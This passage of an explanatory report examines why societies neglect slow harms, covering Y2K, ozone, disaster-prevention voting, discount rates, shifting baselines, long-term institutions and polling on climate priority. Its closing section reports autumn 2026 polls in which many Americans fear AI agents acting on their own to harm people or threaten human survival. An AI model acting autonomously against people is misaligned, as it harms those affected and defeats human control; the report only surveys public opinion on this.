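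The results matched the theory. Groups that knew the threshold usually cooperated enough to avoid disaster, and it made little difference whether they knew the size of the loss. When the threshold was uncertain, cooperation collapsed. In such experiments, players who know the threshold tend to contribute what they pledged, but players who don't know it pledge less than they proposed and then contribute even less.

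Reducing the uncertainty a little may not help. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, predicted that cooperation would succeed if the range of possible thresholds was narrower than a critical width and fail if it was wider. A further experiment strongly supported this. With the payoffs above, the range would have to be narrower than about 16 chips for a player to gain by paying €1 for one more chip. Climate scientists are nowhere near that precise about tipping points, and Barrett told Climate Central that they never could be.

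The players were in small groups, played for small sums and could not punish anyone who broke a pledge. Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that with a known threshold "nature herself enforces an agreement". Governments can also enforce an agreement themselves, as they did through the Montreal Protocol's trade limits.

The experiments explain the difficulty with climate better than the success with ozone. Nobody in 1987 knew of a safe limit for chlorine, and the ozone hole had opened without warning. The uncertainty did little damage because the largest producer of CFCs had good reason to cut production anyway. Y2K more closely resembles the version of the game with a known threshold, because everyone knew the date.

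### The two-digit year

Early computers had so little memory that programmers stored years as two digits, writing 1955 as 55. They expected someone to replace these programs long before 2000. But the practice spread from mainframes to personal computers and to chips inside machinery, as Chris Barton explained in The New Zealand Herald. A program that read 00 as 1900 would calculate that a person born in 1955 was minus 55 years old in 2000. It might also treat a new loan as a century overdue or reject fresh food as long expired.

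The repair was simple in principle. A programmer could find every two-digit year and add the missing digits, or tell the program to treat low numbers as years after 2000. The New York Review of Books called this a "huge and tedious undertaking" because dates could be hidden almost anywhere in a program. It also said nobody could determine how many of the world's roughly 50 billion embedded chips would fail.

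The computer scientist Bob Bemer had written about the fault in the 1970s, with little effect. Most organisations began serious work only after about 1995. They could safely wait longer than governments can with CFCs or CO2, because an unrepaired program does no damage until it has to handle a date after 1999. Programs that dealt with future dates failed early. Some shops' card readers rejected credit cards that expired in 2000, and in 1997 a Michigan grocer sued the suppliers of cash registers that crashed when customers used such cards. The case settled for $250,000.

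That lawsuit was a small example of who would pay for Y2K failures. A company whose computers failed would lose sales and might have to compensate its customers. It could try to recover the money from its software supplier, and shareholders could sue directors who had ignored a well-known risk. American regulators required listed companies to report on their preparations and threatened action against banks that fell behind. In July 1999, Congress reduced the legal risk with a law that gave companies 90 days to fix a fault before a lawsuit could go ahead and limited some damages. By then, most large companies had nearly finished their preparations.

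Nobody knows exactly how much Y2K repairs cost, partly because companies often replaced old computers at the same time, which makes repairs hard to separate from ordinary upgrades. The US Commerce Department estimated in 1999 that American business and government would spend about $100 billion between 1995 and 2001, roughly 0.2% of GDP a year. Worldwide estimates ranged from about $300 billion to $600 billion.

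### Whether the Y2K effort was necessary

Very little went wrong on January 1, 2000. In *The last word on Y2K*, W. Brian Arthur (2000) compared the engineers to rat preventers whom a medieval town had hired at great expense. When no rats came, the town's leaders complained about the bill. The parable illustrates the preparedness paradox, but it is not evidence that the engineers' work prevented failures, because the rats might have stayed away anyway.

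The economist John Quiggin's *The Y2K scare* (2005) concludes that most of the spending was unproductive or at least misdirected. Countries that spent little, such as Russia and China, had few problems, as The Irish Times' *An epic global disaster that failed to materialise* pointed out soon after the date change. The market research company IDC put the worldwide cost of the hype at $70 billion. According to another article by Barton, Basil Logan, who chaired New Zealand's Y2K commission, replied that Russia, Bulgaria and Vietnam depended much less on technology than New Zealand did.

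Logan's reply is sound but incomplete, because Italy and South Korea also started late and they used computers heavily. Shared software better explains their good results. When an American company corrected an operating system or a banking program, customers in Milan and Seoul received the corrected version too. Countries that started late could also use repair tools that others had paid to develop, and skip checks that had already proved pointless elsewhere. Their spending therefore understates the work that protected them, and their good results do not show what would have happened if nobody had done that work.

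Tests before the deadline are more direct evidence that the faults were real. When Chrysler set the clocks forward at one of its car plants in 1997, the security system shut down and nobody could get in or out. Engineers also found many less dramatic faults in payroll, billing and banking programs, any of which would have been expensive to repair while the business was stopped.

A few faults still occurred. A US spy satellite system was out of action for days. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Staff did not notice the error until May.

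The critics' case is strongest for small organisations, many of which did nothing and had little trouble. Quiggin notes in a later essay, *Y2K*, that even an official American report that praised the repair programme concluded that small businesses had been right to "fix on failure", or wait until something broke.

The cost-loss rule shows why this advice suited some organisations and not others. Suppose a shop has a 10% chance of a fault that would cost it $2,000, and a consultant charges $1,000 to check. The expected loss is $200, so the shop should wait. A bank with the same 10% chance of a $500 million failure has an expected loss of $50 million, so it should pay $20 million to prevent it. Fixing on failure also works only if someone notices the failure, as the Sheffield case shows, and if programmers are available when many customers need them on the same day.

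The repairs to large, shared and safety-critical systems were almost certainly worth making, while much of the checking of small firms' computers and embedded chips was not. It is probably too strong to say that most of the spending was wasted. Even IDC, a critic of the hype, put the waste at $70 billion, which is less than a quarter of the lowest estimate of worldwide spending. Nobody can settle the matter because, as Quiggin points out, there was almost no serious peer-reviewed research on the size of the danger or on the costs and benefits of different responses. Governments spent heavily on Y2K with much less evidence than they had about climate change.

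Some overspending on Y2K was predictable. A manager who paid for too many checks would at worst seem overcautious, but one whose computers failed could be fired or sued. The consultants who sold the repairs also had no reason to play down the danger, whereas oil companies had a financial incentive to do so with climate change.

### What the two successes had in common

The ozone and Y2K warnings were not especially accurate. Forecasts of ozone loss shifted from 16% to 2% and did not predict the ozone hole, and popular accounts of Y2K were often wildly exaggerated. Early climate projections were at least as accurate, so accuracy does not explain why governments and companies acted on ozone depletion and Y2K but did much less about climate change.

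The main difference was that those who acted benefited directly. The United States protected its own citizens from skin cancer, and a bank that repaired its software protected its own business. A few organisations could also solve much of the problem for everyone else by changing what chemical plants produced or correcting widely used programs.

The remedies were cheap compared with the likely loss and required little of the public. Refrigerators still kept food cold and payroll computers still worked, so most voters barely noticed the change. Scientists could also check progress on ozone by sampling the air, and programmers could test Y2K repairs by setting a computer's clock forward.

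A fixed deadline helped with Y2K, but timely action does not require one, since ozone depletion had none. Only ozone depletion needed a treaty. Negotiators chose that treaty's trade limits, fund and scheduled revisions, and other negotiators could copy them. These measures would work less well for a problem such as climate change, which involves far larger sums and almost every industry.

Most of these advantages came from the problems themselves, not from the warnings or the people who gave them. But the cost of a remedy is not completely fixed in advance. DuPont had largely stopped looking for CFC substitutes by the early 1980s, when new regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed the search in 1986, when it seemed likely. The prospect of the Montreal Protocol helped produce the substitutes that made it affordable.

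## Short political horizons and slowly accumulating harm

Preventing a slow harm costs money now, but most of the benefit may come after the people who paid for it have left office or died. In a 2015 speech to insurers, Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, called this the "tragedy of the horizon". He said that monetary policy is planned two or three years ahead and financial regulation about a decade, while the worst damage from climate change would come later. By the time climate change threatened financial stability, he said, it might be too late to prevent that damage.

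People often blame such failures on "short-termism", a word that covers three separate problems. Politicians may gain few votes by spending on prevention. Economists may calculate that a distant loss is worth little today. And people may not notice a harm that grows slowly. Solving one problem can leave the others in place. If economists use a lower discount rate, for example, distant losses count for more in their calculations, but politicians may still gain few votes by preventing them.

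### Whether voters reward prevention

The best-known evidence about incentives comes from American natural disasters. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) studied the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in nearly every US county. They added up federal spending in each county over the three years before each election, separating relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control. They estimated how each kind of spending affected the vote for the president's party, controlling for disaster damage, the party's previous result, national swings and fixed differences between counties.

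In U.S. counties, an increase in disaster relief from $1 to $10 per person raised the vote share of the president's party by about 0.77 percentage points, while preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. Presidents therefore had little electoral reason to prepare for disasters. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

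Healy and Malhotra also estimated what preparedness was worth. Increasing it by 1% over two presidential terms cost about $6.7 million and reduced damage in the next term by about 0.105%, or $49.4 million. Each dollar prevented $7.37 of damage in that term. The benefits continue afterwards but shrink as flood defences wear out. Assuming 6% depreciation and 4% interest a year, they estimated a total benefit of about $15 per dollar spent.

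That figure is very uncertain, as the standard error implies a range of roughly $3 to $27. The next project would probably achieve less than the average one, because governments tend to do the most urgent work first, but even $3 would be a good return.

The word "myopic" overstates the results because it suggests that voters care only about the present. Relief in the year before an election had about the same effect as relief over three years, so voters were not just forgetting the earlier spending. They rewarded payments to individuals, but not preparedness spending or relief spent on shared needs such as clearing debris. Since only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, voters may have been responding to who got the money, regardless of whether it came before or after a disaster.

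In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) report a 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults. Asked to choose, 69% would put disaster prevention ahead of relief and 20% would do the opposite. The preference held after respondents heard arguments for relief, and most Trump voters and most people who distrusted the government shared it. Respondents also favoured hypothetical governors who had spent more on prevention. In real referendums, measures to prevent disasters passed about as often as other measures.

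In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short concludes that officials are wrong to assume voters will not reward them for disaster prevention. This is too confident, because the researchers told respondents what each imaginary governor had spent, and few real voters know this about their own governor. In *Natural disasters and voter gratitude* (2024), Morvan and Paty found that French mayors who ran again between 2008 and 2020 gained no electoral benefit from having a prevention plan, even though the plans limited the damage disasters did to town budgets. Voters may not have credited the mayors, since central government officials usually draw up these plans.

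An experiment in flood-prone southern Malawi helps explain how voters can want prevention without rewarding it. Hartmann (2023), in *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, asked people to choose between pairs of imaginary candidates for parliament. Respondents gave more credit for efforts at relief than for efforts at preparedness. But when told that the preparations had worked, they valued them about as much as effective relief. They doubted whether preparation would succeed, and rewarded it more after seeing several examples of success.

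Voters are less willing to pay for prevention if politicians seem to benefit from it, according to UConn Today's *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?*. *Voter Responses to Climate Adaptation in High-Risk Communities* examines a policy that brought incumbents no overall gain in votes. They gained modestly where home insurance had seen little disruption, but not where disruption was chronic and voters may have thought the policy inadequate.

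Politicians also misjudge what the public wants. Legislators typically believe that voters care more about relief than about preparedness, according to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*. If legislators do not publicise their prevention work, voters cannot reward it, and the lack of reward seems to confirm the belief. Publicity might break this cycle. In the late 1990s a federal programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and residents in the work. Healy and Malhotra found that from 1996 to 2000 the change in the vote for the Democrats, who then held the presidency, was about 1.9 points more favourable in participating counties than elsewhere. Other differences between the counties could explain this.

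Together, the studies suggest that prevention wins few votes mainly because voters do not see it or doubt that it works. This problem is probably worse for slow harms. A flood may show voters within a few years whether a new levee works, but they will not see the warming that a carbon tax prevented.

### What a future loss is worth today

Even a government with no elections to fight has to decide how much to spend now to prevent a loss later. Economists do this by discounting. A loss D that occurs t years from now, at a yearly discount rate r, has a present value of

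D / (1 + r)^t

Over a century the choice of rate matters more than almost anything else in the calculation.

| Discount rate | $1 trillion of damage in 10 years | $1 trillion of damage in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | $870 billion | $249 billion |
| 2% | $820 billion | $138 billion |
| 3% | $744 billion | $52 billion |
| 5% | $614 billion | $7.6 billion |
| 7% | $508 billion | $1.2 billion |

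At an annual discount rate of 1.4%, it is worth spending up to $249 billion today to prevent $1 trillion of damage a century from now, but at 5% it is worth spending only up to $7.6 billion.

The lower rate is the one that Nicholas Stern used in a review of climate economics for the British government in 2006. William Nordhaus thought it much too low. Both economists built up their rates from the same formula:

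r = δ + ηg

The discount rate is δ + ηg, where δ is the amount by which welfare counts for less each year only because it comes later, g is the growth rate of income per person, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. Stern set δ at 0.1%, η at 1 and g at 1.3%, which gives a discount rate of 1.4%. Nordhaus used 1.5% for δ and 2 for η, which gives 5.5% with growth of about 2%.

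Stern argued that a person's welfare matters equally whenever that person is born, and that the only good reason to discount it is that future people might not exist. His discount rate for this risk, a δ of 0.1% a year, allows for almost a 10% chance of human extinction within a century. Stern also discounted for economic growth, because people would be 3.6 times as rich as today after a century of 1.3% annual income growth.

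Nordhaus replied that the discount rate should match the returns people earn and expect on their investments. If capital earns 5% a year, a fund of $7.6 billion would grow to $1 trillion in a century and could compensate the victims in full. Spending $249 billion to prevent the same loss would be a poor way to help them. Nordhaus also calculated that Stern's assumptions would justify giving up about 56% of one year's world consumption today to prevent a permanent 0.1% loss in annual consumption starting two centuries from now.

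The second example is a serious problem for Stern, because hardly anyone would accept that sacrifice. But the first depends on a compensation fund that no government has set up, and on returns of 5% continuing for a hundred years. Market rates also reflect what living people want for themselves and their heirs, and people not yet born cannot trade. Stern is more convincing about whose welfare counts, and Nordhaus is more convincing about how to compare prevention with other investments.

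The economist Martin Weitzman showed that uncertainty about the right discount rate is a reason to lean towards the lower one. If 1.4% and 5% are equally likely to be right, the average present value of the trillion-dollar loss is $128 billion. A single rate of about 2.1%, well below the midpoint of 3.2%, would give the same value. In a 2018 survey by Moritz Drupp and colleagues of about 200 experts, the median recommended rate was 2%.

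Governments can change the result of a cost-benefit calculation by changing the discount rate, without disputing any forecast. In 2023 the Biden administration lowered the standard discount rates for evaluating American regulations from 3% and 7% to 2%. In 2025 the Trump administration restored the earlier rates.

Discounting explains much less of the failure to act on harms that are closer in time. Healy and Malhotra's $15 estimate already assumes a 4% discount rate. It would be about $22 at 1.4% and $11 at 7%, so preparedness would be worth paying for at any of these rates. Discounting also doesn't account for the whole failure on climate, since governments did less than even Nordhaus recommended.

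### When gradual change comes to look normal

In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly observed that each generation of researchers took the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal. Stocks could therefore shrink for a century without any generation seeing the full decline. Pauly called this shifting baseline syndrome.

Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, measured how quickly people's baseline for normal weather shifts. They collected 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States, made between March 2014 and November 2016, and counted those about the weather in each county each week. They compared these counts with the local temperature that week, the average for the same week in 1981–1990, and the temperatures of the previous 15 years.

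People posted more about the weather when it was unusual for the place and season. But if the same unusual temperature recurred every year, they stopped remarking on it after about five years. Their idea of normal seemed to come from the weather two to eight years earlier, especially two to four years earlier.

Extreme temperatures still made people unhappy after they had stopped commenting on the weather, so their silence did not mean they had adapted. Moore and colleagues tested this by measuring the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures still made these posts more negative after five to ten years of exposure.

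People can miss a very large change if they remember only recent years. Suppose the climate warms by 0.3°C per decade and people compare each year with the weather about five years before. The difference will average only 0.15°C, however long the warming lasts, and ordinary variation from year to year will easily hide it. After a century, the total warming will be 3°C. Moore and colleagues ran a similar calculation with climate models and a scenario of very high emissions, and found that about a quarter of the years this century would still seem cooler than normal to Americans.

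The result for hot weather is less certain than for cold because it comes from a smaller sample of hot and humid weeks. Twitter users were also not typical Americans. More importantly, as Popular Science's *Like a boiling frog, humans quickly normalize extreme temperatures* points out, the study does not establish that fading surprise changes what people believe about climate change. People learn about climate change from scientists, news and politicians as well as from the weather. Shifting baselines probably remove a source of alarm more than they cause disbelief.

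Official statistics can also make slow harm harder to see. Weather services usually define "normal" as a 30-year average and update it every decade. When the American averages moved from 1981–2010 to 1991–2020, many warm days counted as less abnormal than they would have before. A recent average is useful for planning next year's crops or heating, but tracking slow harm requires a fixed baseline.

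The presentation of data also affects how large a change appears. In experiments with 799 people, *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025) compared a continuous measure, such as average temperature, with a yes-or-no measure, such as whether a lake froze. In the main experiment, participants saw a graph of either a fictional town's winter temperatures or the years in which its lake had frozen. The researchers had matched the strength of the two trends. People who saw the lake data thought climate change had affected the town more. They even thought the temperature had risen more, according to *Informing the Boiling Frog*, the researchers' account of the work.

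The effect was moderate, at 0.40 standard deviations. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who saw the lake data would give the higher rating about 61% of the time. A follow-up with 398 people suggested a reason. Those who saw yes-or-no data were more likely to perceive a sudden shift in the trend, and they agreed more about when it had happened, although the underlying change was gradual.

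Lake records pose a small difficulty for people who want to warn honestly. The records are accurate and mean more to most people than a fraction of a degree, but part of their effect comes from what the researchers call an "illusion" of sudden change. Showing both graphs would avoid misleading anyone. The researchers also left open whether people who perceive a larger change act on it.

### When democracies do invest for the long term

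Elected governments sometimes accept costs now for benefits decades later. In 1983 the US Congress voted to raise payroll taxes and to increase the pension age very gradually from 65 to 67. In the late 1990s Canada raised contributions to its public pension plan from about 6% of covered earnings to 9.9% and invested the surplus, which grew to more than C$700 billion by 2025.

Jacobs (2011), in *Governing for the Long Term*, used the history of pensions in the United States, Canada, Britain and Germany to work out when governments make long-term investments. He concluded that three conditions must be met.

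Electoral risk is one reason governments fail to act on long-term warnings. Voters have limited attention and notice a tax increase sooner than a distant benefit. Governments are more likely to invest when they feel safe from defeat, when the main parties share the blame, or when voters can see that doing nothing will also hurt them.

Politicians must also believe that the investment will pay off. The effects of long-term policies are hard to predict, and a later government may spend the money on something else. Canada reduced the second risk by giving the money to an independent investment board and requiring most provinces to agree to any major change in the plan.

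The last obstacle is the influence of organised groups. Employers, unions and pensioners would usually rather make someone else pay than accept a cost now for a later gain. They become more willing to invest when institutions prevent them from shifting the cost to others.

The Montreal Protocol also met all three of Jacobs's conditions. These conditions help explain why climate policy was harder, since fuel taxes are visible and energy companies had a good chance of avoiding the cost.

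Pension shortfalls are easier to act on than most slow harms, because many of the workers who pay higher contributions will live to collect the pensions, while most people who will suffer from climate change in 2100 cannot vote yet. Pension forecasts are also fairly reliable, because the future pensioners have already been born. Even so, Congress acted in 1983 only months before Social Security would have run short of money to pay full benefits. The programme's trustees have warned for decades that its main fund will run out, now probably in the early 2030s, and Congress has still not agreed on a remedy.

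### Institutions meant to protect the long term

The Oxford Martin School describes two common approaches to short-termism. Legal instruments restrict the choices open to decision-makers, while foresight units give them better information about the future. The evidence for legal instruments is stronger.

Independent central banks have the best record. Politicians are tempted to cut interest rates before an election and leave the inflation to their successors, so many countries have given the decision to officials whom politicians cannot easily dismiss. In 1993 Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found that rich countries with more independent central banks had had lower inflation since the 1950s, with no obvious loss of growth. Some of the difference may come from public opinion, since a public that hates inflation will favour both an independent central bank and other policies that keep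 inflation low. Britain is a cleaner test because investors did not expect the government to give the Bank of England control of interest rates in May 1997. Their expectations of long-term inflation soon fell by about half a percentage point.

This success may not transfer easily to other problems. A central bank has one main measurable goal, a powerful tool for reaching it, and results within a few years. It can also be wrong, as the Federal Reserve was about mortgages before 2008, and its independence then makes the mistake harder for elected officials to correct.

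Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 applies a similar idea to emissions. The government must set a legal limit on emissions, called a carbon budget, for each five-year period about twelve years in advance. The independent Climate Change Committee recommends the limits and reports on progress every year, but ministers and Parliament make the decisions. Britain met its first three budgets, which covered 2008 to 2022. The Act was only partly responsible, because the financial crisis and the pandemic reduced economic activity, and cheaper renewable power would have cut emissions anyway. But the Act does constrain ministers. In 2022 and again in 2024, the High Court ruled that the government's plans for meeting future budgets were unlawful.

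The same committee also advises on how Britain should adapt to a hotter climate, but adaptation has no comparable legal limits. The research institute SEI describes the country's adaptation plans as inadequate and largely unimplemented. Because the country and the advisers are the same in both cases, the contrast suggests that binding limits matter more than expert advice, although progress on adaptation is harder to measure than progress on emissions.

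Even a binding law needs continuing political support. The 2008 Act passed with almost no opposition, but in October 2025 the Conservative Party promised to repeal the Act. A government with a majority in Parliament could repeal it at any time.

Wales's Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015 requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions. It also created a commissioner to speak for people not yet born, who can investigate and make recommendations but cannot block anything. Supporters often cite the Welsh government's 2019 decision to cancel a motorway around Newport, which the commissioner had opposed, but the first minister, Mark Drakeford, gave cost as a main reason, and a planning inspector had found the road compatible with the Act. That same year, a judge in a case about a school closure described the Act's duties as deliberately vague and aspirational.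 The Act may have changed how officials discuss decisions, but there is little evidence that it has often changed what they decide.

Finland's parliament has had a Committee for the Future since 1993. Its 17 members study long-term trends and respond to a report on the future that each government must produce. They do not normally handle bills or budgets. The committee probably makes some politicians better informed, but nobody has shown that it has led Finland to prevent a particular harm.

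In March 2020, while other governments were searching for masks, Finland opened a national stockpile of medical supplies that it had maintained since the Cold War. A permanent agency runs the stockpile and funds it with a small levy on energy, so the money does not depend on how worried politicians are in a given year.

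## Belief in a risk without giving it priority

Finland's levy funds its stockpile even when pandemics get little attention. Most other prevention has to compete for money and votes every year, and it can go unfunded even when nearly everyone believes the danger is real.

Besides belief in a danger and the priority people give it, surveys measure concern (how much it worries them) and willingness to pay (how much money or convenience they would give up to reduce it). People can worry about many dangers at once but can rank only one first. If every voter worried about climate change but ranked it third among the country's problems, one poll could accurately report that all voters were concerned about it, and another that none considered it the most important problem.

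### How Americans rank climate change

| What the question measures | Question | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Is the Earth warming mostly because of human activity? | 48% of adults say yes |
| Concern | Is climate change a very or moderately big problem? | More than half of adults say yes |
| Priority, rated alone | Should it be a high or very high priority for the president and Congress? | 49% of registered voters say yes |
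| Priority, against other issues | Which issue matters most to your vote? | 1% of registered voters choose it |

The belief figure comes from a Pew Research Center survey in March, as reported by Puresource News. Another 22% attributed the warming to natural patterns, so at least 70% accepted that the planet was warming. Only 12% saw no solid evidence of it. The concern figure also comes from Pew, as reported in Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026).

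In Yale's *Climate Change in the American Mind* survey, 35% of registered voters said global warming would be "very important" to their vote in the 2026 congressional election. When they had to choose one issue, global warming ranked 17th out of 25.

For Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, interviewers ask, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" without offering a list of answers. In September 2026, 1% mentioned the environment, pollution or climate change, compared with 30% who mentioned the government and 13% the cost of living. The environmental figure had not risen above 1% all year. Even if everyone in that 1% believed that humans were causing global warming, they made up only about one in fifty of the people who believed it.

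An open-ended question mostly measures what is on people's minds, so 1% understates how many voters care. When Gallup (2024) asked voters to rate issues one at a time before the 2024 presidential election, 21% called climate change "extremely important" to their vote, but it still ranked second from last. Economic issues also dominated Pew's April 2026 survey of national problems (Shepard, 2026, *Americans See Health Care Costs, Deficit, Inflation as Big Problems*). Across 107 countries, people most often named the economy, work, governance and safety as the most important problems (Gallup, 2026, *The World's Most Important Problem*).

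### What people say they would pay

A 2024 study by Peter Andre and colleagues, summarised by Our World in Data, seems to contradict these rankings. It used interviews with almost 130,000 people in 125 countries in 2021 and 2022. Of those asked, 69% said they would contribute 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming. The share was higher in poor countries than in rich ones, and 89% wanted their government to do more.

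People can say yes to an interviewer without paying anything, but in a separate American sample, those who said yes gave 43% more to a climate charity than those who said no. The larger problem is that the question didn't specify a tax or a competing use for the money, and support in principle is a poor guide to how people will vote on a specific measure. Voters in Washington state are more worried about climate change than most Americans, but they rejected a carbon tax in 2016 and a carbon fee in 2018. Opponents could tell them what each measure would do to the price of petrol.

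### Why concern does not become priority

The simplest explanation is that other problems hurt people sooner. Someone who cannot pay this month's rent has good reason to put the cost of living first. But climate change also ranks low among people who are comfortably off, so researchers have looked for other causes.

The psychologist Elke Weber has argued that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that when one worry grows, others shrink. Early evidence included a study of Argentine farmers, who worried less about the climate as they worried more about politics, although the climate risk had not fallen. Research during the COVID-19 pandemic, a much larger test, mostly did not support the theory. Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and June 2020 and found little sign that the pandemic had reduced their belief in climate change or concern about it.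 A later study co-written by Weber found that Twitter users gave less attention to climate change as they gave more to COVID-19. But in surveys in the United States, Italy and China, worry about one did not displace worry about the other.

Polling by Research!America, a group that campaigns for medical research, supports the same conclusion. In 2022, 52% of respondents chose COVID-19 as one of the country's three most serious issues, and 26.5% chose climate change. By 2024 COVID-19 had fallen below 6%, which freed a place on many people's lists, yet climate change stayed at 26.4%. It then dropped to 14.5% in 2026, when the pandemic could no longer be the reason. "Political conflict" fell from 27% to zero at the same time, which suggests that the pollsters changed the list of options, so the drop for climate change may not reflect a real change of opinion. People seem to have a limited capacity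 for attention but not for worry.

Public attention to a risk also fades. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle", in which the public discovers a problem with alarm, expects a quick solution, learns what the solution would cost and then loses interest. American interest in climate change rose around 1988, 2006 and 2019 and fell back each time, though belief in warming did not fall with it. Downs's theory explains these declines better than why interest kept returning. Downs also noticed that institutions created during the enthusiastic stage tend to survive it. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, was created in 1970, when public interest in pollution was near its peak.

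Other people avoid the subject because it is unpleasant. The sociologist Kari Norgaard spent the unusually warm winter of 2000–2001 in a Norwegian town where the snow came late and the ski slopes needed artificial snow. Residents knew about global warming but rarely discussed it, partly because it made them feel guilty and helpless in a country that had grown rich on oil. Norgaard called this implicatory denial, which means accepting a fact while ignoring what it implies for one's own life. Her account of the town is convincing but hard to test elsewhere, since people may also be silent because they are busy with other things. Norwegians did change their behaviour when it became cheap to do so. More than nine in ten new cars in Norway are now electric, largely because of tax exemptions, although the country still exports oil and gas.

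### Misjudging what other people want

People may also hold back because they think few others would join them. Andre and colleagues asked respondents what share of people in their country would give 1% of their income. The average guess was 43%, but the actual figure was 69%. In 110 of the 125 countries, most people thought only a minority would give, according to Carbon Brief's *Why global support for climate action is systematically underestimated*. *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* found that two thirds of Americans worried about climate change, but the average guess was again 43%.

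If this error causes inaction, correcting it should help. In the 125-country survey, people whose guess of the share of others willing to contribute was one percentage point higher were 0.46 percentage points more likely to be willing to contribute. If higher guesses made people more willing, correcting the whole 26-point error would raise willingness by about 12 points. But people's own willingness could instead shape their guesses, because people often assume that others think as they do.

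Experiments suggest that the benefit is much smaller. In *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, Geiger, Köhler and colleagues (2025) told people in 11 countries how many of their fellow citizens believed in human-caused climate change. This had almost no effect on believers' willingness to change their lifestyle or on the priority they gave to government action. At most, it made them slightly more willing to state their opinion. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* tested a similar correction and ten other interventions in 63 countries, and none of the eleven got participants to do more of a tedious task that paid for planting trees.

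Learning that others will act can even discourage people. *Free-Riding for Future* (2021) recruited about 1,500 adults in four German cities before a large climate protest in September 2019 and gave some of them information that changed how many others they expected to attend. Each extra percentage point of expected turnout made a person about 0.67 percentage points less likely to go, apparently because they felt less needed. The misjudgement is widespread, but it explains little of why people give the risk low priority.

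### Events that move an issue up the agenda

A disaster can quickly change people's priorities, but by then it is too late to prevent it. In December 2006, before the financial crisis, 16% of Americans told Gallup that the country's most important problem was an economic one. In February 2009, during the crisis, 86% did.

The political scientist John Kingdon argued in 1984 that governments make large changes when people recognise a problem at the same time as experts have a workable policy ready and the political mood is favourable. A disaster can make people recognise the problem. Thomas Birkland studied such "focusing events" in *After Disaster* (1997) and defined them as sudden, rare and harmful events that the public and policymakers learn about at the same time. For example, Congress had argued for more than a decade about who should pay for oil spills before the tanker Exxon Valdez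 ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year.

Focusing events fail to change policy when nobody has a proposal ready or when opponents can block it. Birkland found that earthquakes led Congress to discuss prevention more than hurricanes did, because scientists and engineers had organised around earthquakes and brought proposals. After a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, about nine in ten Americans supported background checks on more gun sales. The proposal won 54 votes in the Senate but needed 60. The minority who opposed it were more likely to base their vote in elections on the issue than the majority who supported it.

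Slow harms produce few events of this kind, and people can dispute whether a given event was part of the harm. The deaths in Middlesbrough led to the Swann report within two years because doctors could identify the resistant bacteria and Anderson had already proposed restrictions on farmers. The hot American summer of 1988 brought Hansen a large audience, but nobody could prove that warming had caused it, and Congress had no cheap remedy to vote for.

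### AI in the autumn of 2026

In September 2026, leaders of AI companies called for slower development. Soon afterwards, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 30, 2026) found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". It also found that 86% favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development". While 47% wanted companies to slow down, another 30% wanted them to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

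Other polls that month had similar results. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of 2,140 adults interviewed on September 24–28 thought AI was developing "too quickly", including 54% of Republicans. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from September 18, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow development rather than stop it. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), from September 18–21, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious".

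The Quinnipiac question asked whether people were concerned that AI "could potentially" cause human extinction, so the 73% may include people who think this is unlikely. Someone who puts the chance at 1% could honestly say they were "somewhat concerned." The 38% who were very concerned are a better measure of strong feeling. Respondents also worried more about people using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents doing harm on their own (33%).

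AI ranked as low as climate change when people had to name a problem themselves. In Gallup's September poll, 1% mentioned the advancement of computers or technology, up from less than 0.5% in most earlier months of the year. That figure may be slightly too low, because Gallup began interviewing on September 1, before much of the month's news about AI. People who fear losing their jobs to AI may also have answered "unemployment". But the ranking did not change much before the midterm elections on November 3. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) lists the economy, health care and the Iran war as voters' top priorities in late October. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) also ranks AI well behind living costs.

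After the election, the newsletter Transformer wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. This fits polling reported by EconoTimes, in which 72% of people opposed an AI data center in their own community, because a data center is a local issue and easy to vote against.

Voters may still have cared about the larger risks. An issue can decide an election only if voters see a difference between the candidates on it. Labow reports that 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. A voter who badly wanted AI under human control therefore had little reason to choose one party over the other on that issue.

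### When low priority blocks action

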